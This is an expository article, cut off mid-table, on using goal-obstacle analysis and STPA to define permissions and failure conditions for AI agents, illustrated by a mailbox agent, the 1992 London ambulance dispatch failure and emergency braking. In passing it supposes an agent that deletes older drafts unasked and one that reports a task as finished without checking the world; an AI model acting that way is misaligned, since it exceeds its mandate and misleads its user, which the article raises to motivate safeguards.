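# Hazard and obstacle analysis for specifying permissions and failure conditions of AI agents

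## Goals, obstacles, hazards and what the methods assume

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls, in a loop, to carry out a task for a person or organisation. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a request to send an email or delete a record. Once a person lets an agent use their mail and files, someone has to decide which calls the agent may make on its own, which need confirmation first, and which outcomes count as failure even when the task gets done.

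Requirements engineers and safety engineers had methods for such decisions well before language models existed. Requirements engineers work out what a system should achieve and what each part must contribute. Safety engineers work out how the system could do harm and what would prevent that. Both groups developed their methods for things like trains, aircraft and power plants, with software that programmers wrote instruction by instruction. A language model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, and it is an open question how much of the older reasoning still applies.

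### One mailbox

Take a translator, Ines, who works for several companies. She gives an agent access to her mail account and to a folder of contracts and draft translations, and asks it to answer clients who write in for their documents. She wants two things:

- A client who asks for one of their documents has it within a working day.
- Only people whom Ines has approved for a document read it.

Each of these is a goal, a condition that the whole system should satisfy, people and surroundings included. The agent cannot satisfy the second one alone, because no software in Ines's account can see who is looking at a screen in a client's office. So the analyst breaks the goal into subgoals that together suffice for it, and keeps going until each can go to one component or one person. This is goal refinement, the central step of KAOS, a requirements method whose name stands for "Keep All Objectives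 Satisfied". As van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, explain, a component can take on a subgoal only if it is able to monitor and control the things that the subgoal mentions. (They call every active component an "agent", human operators included. Here the word means an AI agent only.)

For Ines's second goal the refinement might end in four statements:

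1. Requirement on the agent: it mails a document only to addresses on that document's list.
2. Environment assumption about Ines: she lists an address only if its owner has her approval for the document.
3. Environment assumption about the clients: nobody but the owner of an address reads what arrives there.
4. Domain property: a mailed document reaches its readers only through the addresses on the message.

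A requirement is a lowest-level goal assigned to the software being built. An environment assumption is a lowest-level goal assigned to something outside that software, which the software cannot enforce. A domain property describes how the surroundings work, regardless of what anyone wants. According to van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, engineers can negotiate or weaken a goal, which states what should happen, but not a domain property, which states what is the case.

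An obstacle is a possible condition that, given what analysts know of the domain, makes a goal false. For example, Ines might forget to remove a former employee's address from a list, or a client's assistant might have the password to the client's mailbox. In both cases, the agent meets its requirement but the wrong person still reads the document.

Safety engineers tend to start with the loss, an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, such as a competitor reading the manual of an unreleased product. A hazard is a system state that, in bad enough circumstances, leads to a loss. In this example, it might be a confidential manual in a mailbox that an unapproved person can open. Nobody may ever open it, but whether a loss occurs then depends on luck. The KAOS literature uses the word a little differently. *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* (van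 Lamsweerde, 2012) classifies a hazard as an obstacle to a safety goal. From here on, "hazard" means the system state.

Ines would write down permissions and failure conditions. A permission is a rule stating which tool calls the agent may make, on which data and under which conditions. Hers could allow the agent to send a file to any address on the file's list, require her confirmation for any other recipient, and forbid deletion. A failure condition is a stated state or event that counts as the system having failed, whatever else it achieved. For example, the system has failed if an unapproved person holds a copy of a contract, even if five hundred other clients got their files on time.

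Anyone writing failure conditions has to decide which circumstances the system should be responsible for. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) adapt KAOS to systems with learned components. They pass a violation on to requirements analysis only if it occurs under conditions the system was meant to handle, and they call other violations spurious. One of their examples is an automatic brake in extreme fog, which they take as a sign that the operating conditions were defined too loosely. Ines has to make the same kind of choice about a thief who has stolen a client's password. She may put that case outside the agent's responsibility, but the distinction will matter little to a client whose manual has leaked.

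### What the specification has to prove

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the test for whether such a set of statements is good enough, in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave, in her own account of the work, sums up its view of requirements in a line: the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". What the customer wants is a condition out in the world, and the software is a means to it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the test as

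$$E, S \vdash R$$

$R$ is the condition the customer wants. $E$ is the set of known facts about the environment, which other authors write as $D$ or $K$. $S$ is the specification of how the machine must behave at its boundary with the environment. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ can be deduced from $E$ and $S$ without further knowledge of the environment. Jackson calls $R$ the requirement. In KAOS, $R$ is a goal, and a "requirement" is a part of $S$. We use the KAOS terms here, so the specification is the set of all requirements on the software.

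Ines's four statements together imply that every reader of a document the agent mailed has her approval. Suppose somebody reads such a document. It came through an address on the message (the domain property), and that address is on the document's list (the requirement). The reader owns the address (the assumption about clients), and the owner has Ines's approval (the assumption about Ines). The argument needs all four statements, and only one of them is about the agent.

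A permission covers less than the specification does. Jackson requires that programmers be able to reduce a specification to statements of two forms. One obliges the machine to bring about an event $e$ within a set time once a condition $c$ holds. The other forbids the machine from letting $e$ happen while $c$ holds. Permissions use only the second form. Ines's first goal, about a working day, also needs the first, because an agent that never sends anything would comply with every permission she could write and still be useless to her clients.

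Jackson also requires that the machine, which controls the event $e$, be able to evaluate $c$ from the history of shared phenomena. These are events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment, such as switching on the motor in a lift.

A tool call is a shared phenomenon too, and *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) lists it next to a button click. A rule such as "never write to strangers" is not yet a permission, because no tool call shows whether somebody is a stranger. Someone has to replace "strangers" with something the software can check, like the list of addresses. Sometimes no replacement exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel the request of a passenger who gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do this, and the customer has to change the lift. Ines may also have to change her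 surroundings, for example by making clients log in to fetch a document.

The two forms also differ in what can guarantee them. An enforcement point is software outside the model, sometimes only a few lines of ordinary code, that checks a tool call before it takes effect. It can block a message to an unlisted address regardless of why the model tried to send it, but it cannot make the model find the right contract and send it by five o'clock.

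### Four ways of looking for trouble

The entailment test does not show where to look for the conditions that would break it. Obstacle analysis starts from goals, requirements and environment assumptions, negates them, and produces trees of conditions that would defeat each one, along with new goals as countermeasures. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from losses, hazards and a map of who controls what, and produces a list of unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe when a controller causes a hazard by giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, or applying it for too long or too short a time. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) starts from a description of the design, applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to its parts, and produces a record of deviations with their causes and consequences. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) starts from individual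 components or steps, identifies how each could fail, and produces a ranked table of failures and their effects.

All four methods could identify the same misdirected email. Obstacle analysis would record it as an obstacle to the goal about approved readers, STPA as a send command given in the wrong context, HAZOP as a deviation in the recipient field, and FMEA as a failure mode of the mail step. The analyst's starting point mostly affects which other problems they find.

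### Six assumptions

All of this reasoning rests on premises that engineers could often leave unstated when the software was conventional. Six of them matter for agents:

1. A component that receives a requirement will meet it.
2. Analysts know the domain well enough to list what can go wrong.
3. The surroundings behave as assumed.
4. The analyst, and not the component, breaks goals into subgoals.
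5. Analysts can estimate the likelihood of failure.
6. People and monitors notice errors and correct them in time.

The entailment uses $S$ as a premise, so it establishes the goal only if the machine behaves as $S$ describes. Jackson could reasonably rely on that, because a programming manual states what each instruction does to each register, and programmers can build on it without knowing anything about lifts. KAOS analysts assume less, since they look for obstacles to software requirements too, but they still aim for a corrected set of requirements that the software then meets. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that with machine learning, $S$ is often underspecified because the behaviour comes from data. *4D-ARE* (2026), a paper on requirements for language-model agents, goes further. It argues that goal-oriented methods assume consistent behaviour, while language-model agents are probabilistic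 and need "must not do" rules as primary constraints. The complaint about prohibitions seems overstated, given that one of Jackson's two forms is a prohibition. The point about consistency is more serious, because if $S$ holds only most of the time, the deduction no longer guarantees $R$ and gives no figure for how often $R$ will fail.

A list of obstacles can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge of the domain. KAOS has a formal criterion for a complete set of obstacles, but van Lamsweerde and Letier say that a set meeting it is complete only with respect to the known properties of the domain. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. Air conditioning also speeds up the motor, and an analyst who never thinks of it will not find that obstacle by manipulating formulas. In Ines's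 case, the missing fact could be that one client's address forwards to forty people. Bennaceur and colleagues search for failures by generating simulated scenarios, and they don't claim completeness either, because the search covers only the factors that somebody has put into it.

An assumption can also be false even though the analyst has written it down. Van Lamsweerde cites the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day, where the braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. When a plane slides on a film of water, it moves but its wheels do not turn, so even a correct derivation from that assumption is no help. Jackson adds that $E$ has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. Ines may keep her lists carefully in the first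 month and hardly look at them in the sixth because the agent has been handling the mail.

The fourth assumption, which hardly needed stating for conventional software, is that the analyst refines the goals before the system runs, so colleagues can check that the subgoals suffice and look for obstacles to each. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, argues that nobody can fix an agent's specification at design time, because the agent starts from requests like "prepare for a business trip". He proposes fixing the boundaries of the job in advance and filling in the specification at run time, from company policies and other domain knowledge. He supports this with two conceptual case studies and no measurements, but the difficulty he describes is easy to reproduce. If Ines writes "sort out the Keller contract", the agent might decide to find the latest version, delete the older drafts and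 mail the other party. No analyst has seen these subgoals, and none can negate them to look for obstacles until they exist.

Almost any goal has endless obstacles, so analysts use estimates of likelihood to decide when to stop looking. In van Lamsweerde's 2012 lectures, the search ends when domain experts judge that the remaining obstacles are unlikely or have acceptable consequences. Ines could use the same estimates to decide which calls should require confirmation, since a prompt for every email would take up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Goals of the form "in at least 95% of cases" are harder to work with than all-or-nothing ones. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde noted that engineers had little support for them, although his later lectures cover probabilistic goals and obstacles.

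The sixth assumption covers whatever the software cannot do. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a nuclear plant whose software must trigger emergency cooling when water pressure drops, except during normal start-up and cool-down. The software cannot tell which phase the plant is in, so a human operator gets one button to block the cooling system and another to reset it. The plant's safety then depends on an environment assumption about the operator. The obstacles to that assumption are that the operator presses "block" at the wrong time or forgets to press "reset". A confirmation prompt puts Ines in the operator's position. It protects her clients only if she reads the recipient's address before she clicks yes, on the two-hundredth prompt as well as the first. Automatic monitors also need something reliable to observe. Park warns of agents that take a successful call as proof that a task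 is finished, without checking whether anything changed in the world.

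## The London ambulance dispatch system: obstacle analysis step by step

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Control-room staff wrote each emergency on a paper form, sent the form along a conveyor belt, and used notes and radio reports of vehicle locations to choose an ambulance. On 26 October the service switched to a computer-aided dispatch system, which management wanted to choose the ambulance in all but the most complex cases. Like an AI agent, the dispatch software worked from records that it could not check against the world, and most of its orders took effect only if people acted on them.

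### Two failures of different kinds

According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, calls disappeared, more than one ambulance arrived at the same incident, and other ambulances took several hours to arrive. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system "did what it had been designed to do". But the design needed near-perfect information about every vehicle's location and availability.

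That information was often wrong. Messages were lost in radio black spots and on busy channels. Some crews pressed the status buttons in the wrong order or not at all, and some drove off in a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. In the months before 26 October, staff had caught such errors because they had paper copies and could override the software's choice. On that day, management took away the paper copies, separated the people who allocated ambulances from the radio operators, merged three divisions into one, and told staff to use only the allocations the software proposed.

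The system went live at seven in the morning, when there was little to do, and staff coped. As incidents increased, so did the number of wrong records. The software sent two ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free. Incidents that a crew had already dealt with returned to the waiting list because the crew's status reports were incomplete. Error messages accumulated, and unanswered ones generated more. The screens slowed down, and callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was. Average ringing time peaked at around ten minutes. Frustrated crews may then have pressed the status buttons correctly even less often. Demand does not explain this, since on both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October.

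The failure on 4 November was much simpler. A minor programming error crashed the system, and the switch to the backup, which nobody had tested adequately, did not work. Staff went back to pen and paper.

In terms of Jackson's entailment, $E$ was false in October and $S$ was false in November. The October software had problems too, since it went live with 81 open problem reports, including one about misreading the status of vehicles. But fixing all 81 would still have left radio black spots, so $E$ would still have been false.

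### The goal in words and in logic

In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier used the failed system as their main test case. One of their central goals is that, for every answered call about an incident, the service mobilises an ambulance within three minutes, and that this ambulance is available and at most eleven minutes from the scene. The numbers come from a national standard, which allowed fourteen minutes from taking the call to arriving. In temporal logic the goal is

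$$\mathit{Responded}(cl) \land \mathit{About}(cl, inc) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 3m}\, \exists a : \mathit{Mobilized}(a, inc) \land \bullet[\mathit{Available}(a) \land \mathit{TimeDist}(a.Loc, inc.Loc) \le 11]$$

for every call $cl$ and incident $inc$. The diamond $\Diamond$ means "at some time in the future", here within three minutes. The dot $\bullet$ means "in the previous state". The formula needs it because an ambulance stops being available once it has a job. The double arrow $\Rightarrow$ means that the implication holds at all times, not only now.

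KAOS sorts goals into four patterns. In their formulas, $C$ is the current condition, $T$ is the target, $N$ is a new condition that ends an obligation, and $W$ means "always, unless".

- **Achieve**, $C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$: if $C$ holds, $T$ holds sooner or later. The mobilisation goal has this form, with a deadline.
- **Cease**, $C \Rightarrow \Diamond \neg T$: if $C$ holds, $T$ stops sooner or later. For example, an ambulance's assignment to an incident ends after the crew has finished there.
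- **Maintain**, $C \Rightarrow T$ or $C \Rightarrow T\,W\,N$: $T$ holds whenever $C$ does, or from then on unless $N$ occurs. An ambulance allocated to an incident stays allocated to it unless it arrives.
- **Avoid**, $C \Rightarrow \neg T$ or $C \Rightarrow \neg T\,W\,N$: the same, with $T$ ruled out. No second ambulance sets out for an incident that needs only one.

For an AI agent, a permission is usually an Avoid goal in which $T$ is a tool call. Failure conditions can come from any of the four patterns, since each describes what is true when the goal is violated.

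### When a condition counts as an obstacle

An obstacle $O$ to a goal $G$, given the domain properties $Dom$, has to meet two conditions:

$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \qquad\qquad \{O, Dom\} \not\models \mathit{false}$$

The first condition means that the goal is false if $O$ occurs. The second means that $O$ is consistent with what the analyst knows of the domain, so it could occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate the second condition with a device that should sound an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. Someone might propose the obstacle that the alarm stays silent during start-up and that the device is at some point both running and starting up with low pressure. This would defeat the goal, but the device cannot be in both modes at once, so the analyst can drop the obstacle.

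A set of obstacles is domain-complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

$$\{\neg O_1, \ldots, \neg O_n, Dom\} \models G$$

An example close to the Warsaw landing shows how much this depends on $Dom$. The goal is that reverse thrust is enabled whenever a plane is moving on the runway. The analyst splits it into a requirement on the software (if the wheels are turning, reverse thrust is enabled) and an environment assumption (if the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning). Three domain properties state what turning wheels require:

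- (D1) If the wheels are turning, they are out.
- (D2) If the wheels are turning, nothing is blocking them.
- (D3) If the wheels are turning, the plane is not aquaplaning.

Each one yields an obstacle to the assumption. The plane could be moving on the runway with its wheels not out, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning.

To check whether the three are complete, suppose that none of them occurs. A plane moving on the runway then has its wheels out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning. It would be natural to conclude that the wheels are turning, but D1 to D3 don't support that conclusion. They say what must be true *if* the wheels turn, and nothing about what makes them turn. The missing step is a fourth property:

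- (D4) If a plane is moving on the runway with its wheels out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning, then its wheels are turning.

The set passes the formal check for completeness if and only if $Dom$ includes D4, so in practice the analyst has to assert that there is no fourth reason.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the same check more cautiously by forming a leftover obstacle, in which the goal fails even though none of the listed obstacles is present. If a domain property rules this out, the list is complete. If not, the analyst either looks for specific causes or keeps the leftover in the tree. For Ines, it would be "an unapproved person reads a document, and the list was current, the address was correct and nobody shared a password". Keeping that line is a good idea even if she can't think of an example, because she can add unexpected causes under it later.

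### Deriving a branch of the tree

Regression finds obstacles by working backwards from the negated goal. For an Achieve goal $C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$ it has three steps:

1. Negate the goal. This gives $\Diamond(C \land \Box \neg T)$, where $\Box$ means "always in the future": at some point $C$ holds and $T$ never follows.
2. Find a domain property $T \Rightarrow P$, which states something that $T$ requires.
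3. Replace "never $T$" with "never $P$". Since $T$ cannot hold without $P$, the result still defeats the goal, and it is more specific.

The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the obstacle is concrete enough to imagine happening and to do something about.

Take the goal that once a crew intervenes at an incident, the incident is eventually resolved:

$$\mathit{Intervention}(a, inc) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathit{Resolved}(inc)$$

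Negating it gives the top of the tree. For some ambulance $a$ and incident $inc$,

$$\Diamond\,[\mathit{Intervention}(a, inc) \land \Box \neg \mathit{Resolved}(inc)]$$

What does resolving an incident require? One domain property is that every injured patient who critically needs some resource, such as oxygen, has a unit of it in use on them. Replacing "never resolved" with the negation of this property produces the first subobstacle, critical care not given to a patient:

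$$\Diamond\,[\mathit{Intervention}(a, inc) \land \Box\, \exists p, r : \mathit{Injured}(p, inc) \land \mathit{CriticallyNeeds}(p, r) \land \neg \exists ru : \mathit{Unit}(ru, r) \land \mathit{UsedOn}(ru, p)]$$

Here $p$ is a patient, $r$ a kind of resource and $ru$ one unit of it. The next question is what it takes to use a unit on a patient. According to a second domain property, the unit has to be in the ambulance and not in use on somebody else. So the last part of the formula becomes a condition on every unit $ru$ of the resource:

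$$\mathit{Unit}(ru, r) \rightarrow [\mathit{InAmbulance}(ru, a) \rightarrow \exists p' \ne p : \mathit{UsedOn}(ru, p')]$$

The subobstacle "insufficient resource in ambulance" occurs when the ambulance carries no units of the resource or when every unit it carries is already in use on another patient.

The completeness check then shows that this leaves out a case: a patient could go without care although a free unit is in the ambulance. "Available resource not used on patient" is therefore added to the tree next to the earlier obstacle. Refining both obstacles gives causes such as wrong information about the incident, wrong information about the patient, and equipment that is out of order. The first two causes lead back to the dispatch software, whose incident form may be inaccurate or incomplete. Another branch starts from a second property of resolved incidents, that every injured patient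 gets to a hospital, and ends in obstacles such as a hospital without a free bed.

Each step needs a fact about ambulances or hospitals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest collecting these facts during the analysis by asking domain experts what the target requires. They also provide a library of ready-made patterns so the analyst doesn't have to work through the derivations.

One of these patterns is used to find conditions that must persist. For a mobilised ambulance to arrive within eleven minutes, it must stay mobilised and its remaining travel time to the scene must keep falling. The first condition fails if the ambulance is called off or redirected on the way, and the second fails if it stops or goes the wrong way. The travel-time condition is too strong if taken literally, since an ambulance can wait briefly at a junction and still arrive in time, but the obstacles it leads to (breakdowns,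 traffic, a crew lost in an unfamiliar district) are real.

### Wrong information

Analysts can also find obstacles with rules of thumb, which take less work but don't guarantee correct or complete results. The most useful ones for the London system apply whenever a component must observe something to do its job. The information may be unavailable or arrive too late, or the component's record may differ from the actual state. Van Lamsweerde and Letier divide this last case by its cause. The examples in the right-hand column come from Ines's mailbox.

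| Cause of the wrong record | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information provided | Someone supplied a false value | A client's secretary gives the wrong address |
| Information corrupted | The value changed on its way | A conversion tool cuts off part of a file name |
| Information outdated | The value was right earlier | An approved reader has left the company |
| Information forgotten | The component no longer has the value | Ines's instruction has dropped out of the text that the model works from |
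| Wrong inference | The component drew a false conclusion from correct information | The agent takes a forwarded request for a request from the client |
| Confusion | The component mixed up two items, two values of one item, or two units | The agent sends one Keller company's contract to the other |

The causes the inquiry lists for inaccurate vehicle records fit these classes quite well. Late status reports produce outdated information, and swapped call signs confuse two items.

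### Nine ways to resolve an obstacle

One of the most damaging obstacles in London occurred when the software sent a station a mobilisation order for one ambulance and the crew took another. From then on, the software listed the wrong vehicle as busy. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a range of strategies for such obstacles and try most of them on this one.

*Goal substitution* replaces the goal with another way to achieve the same higher goal. For example, the order could name the incident and leave the choice of vehicle to the crew. *Agent substitution* assigns the goal to a different agent, which in KAOS means any component or person. The same example is also an agent substitution, because the choice of vehicle moves from the software to the crew.

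*Prevention* adds a goal that the obstacle condition $OC$ never occurs:

$$\Box \neg OC$$

In London, this would be a rule that no ambulance leaves without its own order. Station staff could enforce it, or an automatic system could stop a vehicle from leaving unless its onboard terminal shows an order. The automatic system would be a physical enforcement point, but it would also stop a crew whose terminal is broken, which is a serious objection in an ambulance service.

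*Weakening the goal* (the authors call it deidealisation) changes the promise so that the obstacle no longer breaks it. The goal that every mobilised ambulance arrives is false if one breaks down on the way. The weaker version covers only ambulances that do not break down before they arrive:

$$\mathit{Mobilized}(a, inc) \land (\neg \mathit{Breakdown}(a)\ W\ \mathit{Intervention}(a, inc)) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathit{Intervention}(a, inc)$$

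If this goal is weakened, another must be strengthened so that patients still get help. The stronger goal requires the service to mobilise, for every reported incident, an ambulance that does not break down on the way. Weakening the first goal without strengthening the second only hides the failure.

*Domain transformation* changes the surroundings. If the printed order no longer gave the incident's location, and only the terminal in the assigned ambulance showed it, a crew could not usefully take another vehicle. According to the paper, this is risky if terminals are likely to break down. *Reduction* makes the obstacle rarer, for example by rewarding crews who follow the order. Sending ambulances only to incidents in their own division is another example, because crews get lost less often in streets they know. The service had such a policy before October 1992, dropped it for the new system,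 and restored it in the system's successor.

The remaining strategies accept that the obstacle will sometimes occur. *Restoration* requires that the goal become true again afterwards:

$$OC \Rightarrow \Diamond G$$

If an allocated ambulance does not respond, for example, the system signals this and allocates another one. *Mitigation* limits the consequences:

$$OC \Rightarrow G'$$

In weak mitigation, $G'$ is a weaker version of the original goal, while in strong mitigation it is the higher goal that the original one served. For example, if a mine floods despite its pumps, an alarm gets the miners out, and the higher goal that nobody drowns is still met. For the ambulance order, mitigation means that the crew tells the radio operator which vehicle it took, and the operator corrects the record. *Tolerance* means doing nothing, which is reasonable if the consequences are minor.

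Only some of these strategies produce permissions. The table applies each strategy to an obstacle Ines already knows about, a former employee's address still on a document's list.

| Strategy | Ines's change | What it becomes in her specification |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Clients log in to fetch documents | The permission to mail documents disappears |
| Agent substitution | The client company keeps the list | An environment assumption about the company |
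| Prevention | The agent mails only to addresses that the company has reconfirmed this month | A permission |
| Weakening | She promises only that each reader had her approval at the last review | A narrower failure condition |
| Domain transformation | Files open only with a current company login | A changed domain property |
| Reduction | She gets a monthly reminder to check the lists | Neither; the obstacle becomes rarer |
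| Restoration | The agent withdraws a shared link within an hour of a reported error | A duty to act, and a failure condition if the hour passes |
| Mitigation | The agent tells the client the same day who received the file | A duty to act, and a failure condition if it stays silent |
| Tolerance | She accepts the risk for manuals that are already public | An exception to the failure condition |

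Restoration works only for effects that somebody can undo. Ines can withdraw a link but not an attachment that a stranger has downloaded, which is a good reason to use prevention for irreversible tool calls. The mine example helps in deciding where to set failure conditions. If a higher goal can still be met when a lower one fails, the failure condition belongs to the higher goal, and the lower one needs only a countermeasure.

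A countermeasure can also fail for the same reason as the thing it protects. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (2014), make this a formal condition. The obstacle must not defeat the countermeasure $CG$ as well:

$$\{O, Dom\} \not\models \neg CG$$

The countermeasure, together with suitably weakened versions of the other subgoals, must also secure some goal above the one that failed, though that higher goal may be weakened too. Confirmation prompts meet the first condition for some obstacles and not others, so the analyst has to check them against each one. If the agent picked the wrong address from a correct list, asking Ines can help because she may notice the mistake. But if she wrongly believes the former employee still works there, she will confirm the address for the same reason that she left it on the list, and the prompt adds nothing.

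### What a component can be responsible for

Several of these strategies reassign a goal to a different component, which may not be able to achieve it. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002) gives a test for this, called realisability. It describes a component by the variables it monitors, the variables it controls, and a rule that sets the next values of the controlled variables from the history of both kinds. A goal is realisable by the component if some such rule produces exactly the histories that the goal allows.

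A pump controller that cannot observe the water level could meet the goal "the pump is on when the water is high" by never switching the pump off. The test rejects this assignment because the controller's behaviour would be more restrictive than the goal requires, which the word "exactly" rules out. This seems stricter than necessary for permissions. A rule that blocks all mail to outsiders is more restrictive than Ines's second goal requires, but she may prefer it for some documents.

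The authors prove that a goal is unrealisable by a component if and only if at least one of five things is true:

1. The goal mentions something that the component can neither monitor nor control.
2. The goal constrains something that the component does not control.
3. The goal makes present behaviour depend on the future.
4. Circumstances outside the component's control can make the goal impossible.
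5. The goal sets no deadline, so no finite stretch of behaviour can ever violate it.

The ambulance goal fails the test for the dispatch software on three counts. The software cannot observe where the incident is, where the ambulances are or which of them are free. It cannot move the ambulances, because crews drive them. And if no free ambulance is near the scene, nothing the software does will meet the goal.

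Letier and van Lamsweerde refine the goal until these problems are gone. They introduce an incident form and make the call taker responsible for filling it in promptly and accurately. They split mobilisation in two, so that the software issues an allocation order and the ambulance staff act on it. They add a goal that every location always has a free ambulance within eleven minutes, and they relax the software's goal when there is none. Finally, they give each ambulance a record in the system and add a goal that the record is accurate. The software's remaining goal is to issue an order within a set time for an ambulance that, *according to its record*, is free and close enough to the location *on the form*.

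The software can realise this goal, and could have met it on 26 October even with half the records wrong. The accuracy goals now cover whether the records match what is happening in London, and many of them are environment assumptions about crews, radio operators and call takers. The inquiry found that the project team had not fully appreciated the effects of imperfect information. A written accuracy goal would at least have made somebody responsible for keeping that information accurate.

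The same test works for an AI agent, which monitors what its tools return and controls the calls it makes. "Delete no file that Ines will need later" depends on the future, so she has to replace it, perhaps with a rule that the agent may only move files to an archive. "Send the signed contract today" is impossible if the client hasn't signed. "Answer every client eventually" has no deadline, so it would be useless as a failure condition because the agent could always still answer tomorrow.

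Realisability shows only that some rule would meet the goal. A programmer can write that rule down, but nobody knows whether training has produced it in a learned component. It therefore makes sense to run the test twice, once for the model and once for the enforcement point. The enforcement point can enforce the rule about recipients, but it usually can't tell which of four drafts is the final contract. The model may be able to work that out from the folder, but then Ines is relying on a requirement she can test but not enforce. Such a requirement needs its own countermeasure, such as showing her the draft before it goes out.

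### Comparing the derived obstacles with what happened

Van Lamsweerde and Letier compared their obstacles with the October and November 1992 failures, and report that the obstacles cover the problems that occurred and many that did not. Their published lists for two goals, getting the allocated ambulance moving and knowing that it has moved, contain 35 main entries. Eight of these match events from 1992. One obstacle, a crew taking a different vehicle, is counted twice among the eight because it obstructs two goals.

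| Derived obstacle | What happened in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Mobilisation order not sent | No telephone line was free |
| Order not transmitted to the station | Radio congestion and black spots |
| Order taken by another ambulance | Crews took a different vehicle |
| Crew forgets to acknowledge | Crews did not press the status buttons |
| Crew pushes the wrong button | Crews pressed the buttons in the wrong order |
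| Acknowledgement not delivered | Communication bottleneck and black spots |
| Acknowledgement received but ignored | The system failed to catch all the data |

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors reconstructed the goals after the failure, using an inquiry report that describes it in detail. Someone who has read that crews took the wrong vehicles is likely to write a goal requiring crews to take the right ones. The comparison shows that the method can express what went wrong, but not that an analyst in 1991, working only from the system's requirements, would have written the same goals or picked these obstacles out of the 35. The authors themselves write only that handling the obstacles would "hopefully" have prevented such scenarios. They also applied the method to a meeting scheduler, for which Colin Potts had earlier found 17 obstacles informally, and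 derived all 17 and a dozen more. That is a somewhat better test because the starting list came from someone else, but they knew the list beforehand.

An obstacle tree also shows little about how obstacles combine. In London each missed button or lost message was a small problem, and the control room had coped with such problems for months. The system collapsed because these problems made each other worse once staff could no longer correct the records. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations made the individual obstacles worse and recommend resolutions that deal with them together. But the branches of their tree list alternatives, each sufficient on its own to defeat a goal, and none of them shows the loop in which wrong records led to slow screens, then angry crews, then more wrong records.

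## Automatic emergency braking: hazard analysis with a learned component

The obstacle tree for London could not represent the loop in which wrong records led to more wrong records. STPA starts from such loops. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as specified. One of their examples is a car ferry service in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars and nobody could drive them ashore, although no part of any car had failed.

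Automatic emergency braking is convenient for learning STPA because it has one narrow task, which is to apply the brakes if a collision is about to happen and the driver does not react in time.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the brake, a short list might be:

- Loss 1: People die or suffer injuries.
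- Loss 2: The car or something around it suffers damage.
- Hazard 1: The car is heading for an obstacle and can no longer stop short of it.
- Hazard 2: The car brakes hard, or stands still, in moving traffic although the road ahead is clear.

Both hazards describe the whole car rather than its parts. Leveson and Thomas classify "brake failure" as a cause of a hazard, and warn that analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the system, such as "the car must be able to stop before hitting any obstacle in its path".

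For a stationary obstacle, a little physics makes Hazard 1 exact. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes take hold and a deceleration $a$ afterwards, the car needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 17 metres to stop, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s². If rain halves the deceleration, it needs about 31 metres. A brake command given 20 metres from a parked lorry would therefore prevent a collision on a dry road but not on a wet one.

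The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above the things it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. At the top is the driver, who can brake, accelerate or switch the system off. Below the driver is the braking controller, which sends commands to the brakes. Radar, a camera and wheel sensors send it feedback.

Each controller has a control algorithm, which is the rule it uses to select commands, and a process model, which is its record of the situation. Here the record covers whether there is an obstacle, how far away it is, how fast the gap is closing and whether the driver is already braking. The London software's list of free ambulances was also a process model.

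An arrow in the diagram means that a command or report can pass along it, but the command may not be carried out and the report may be false. Drawing the diagram can reveal missing inputs. For example, the formula depends on how slippery the road is, so if no arrow brings that information to the controller, it cannot determine when a command would be too late.

### One row for the braking command

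In the third step, analysts take each command and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. They go through the four types of unsafe control action in turn. A complete row for the braking command could look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not give the brake command when the car is heading for an obstacle and the driver is not braking | 1 | It must brake in this situation |
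| Given | It gives the command when the road ahead is clear | 2 | It must not brake when the road ahead is clear |
| Given, with the wrong force | It gives the command with too little force to stop within the remaining gap | 1 | It must use enough force to stop within the gap |
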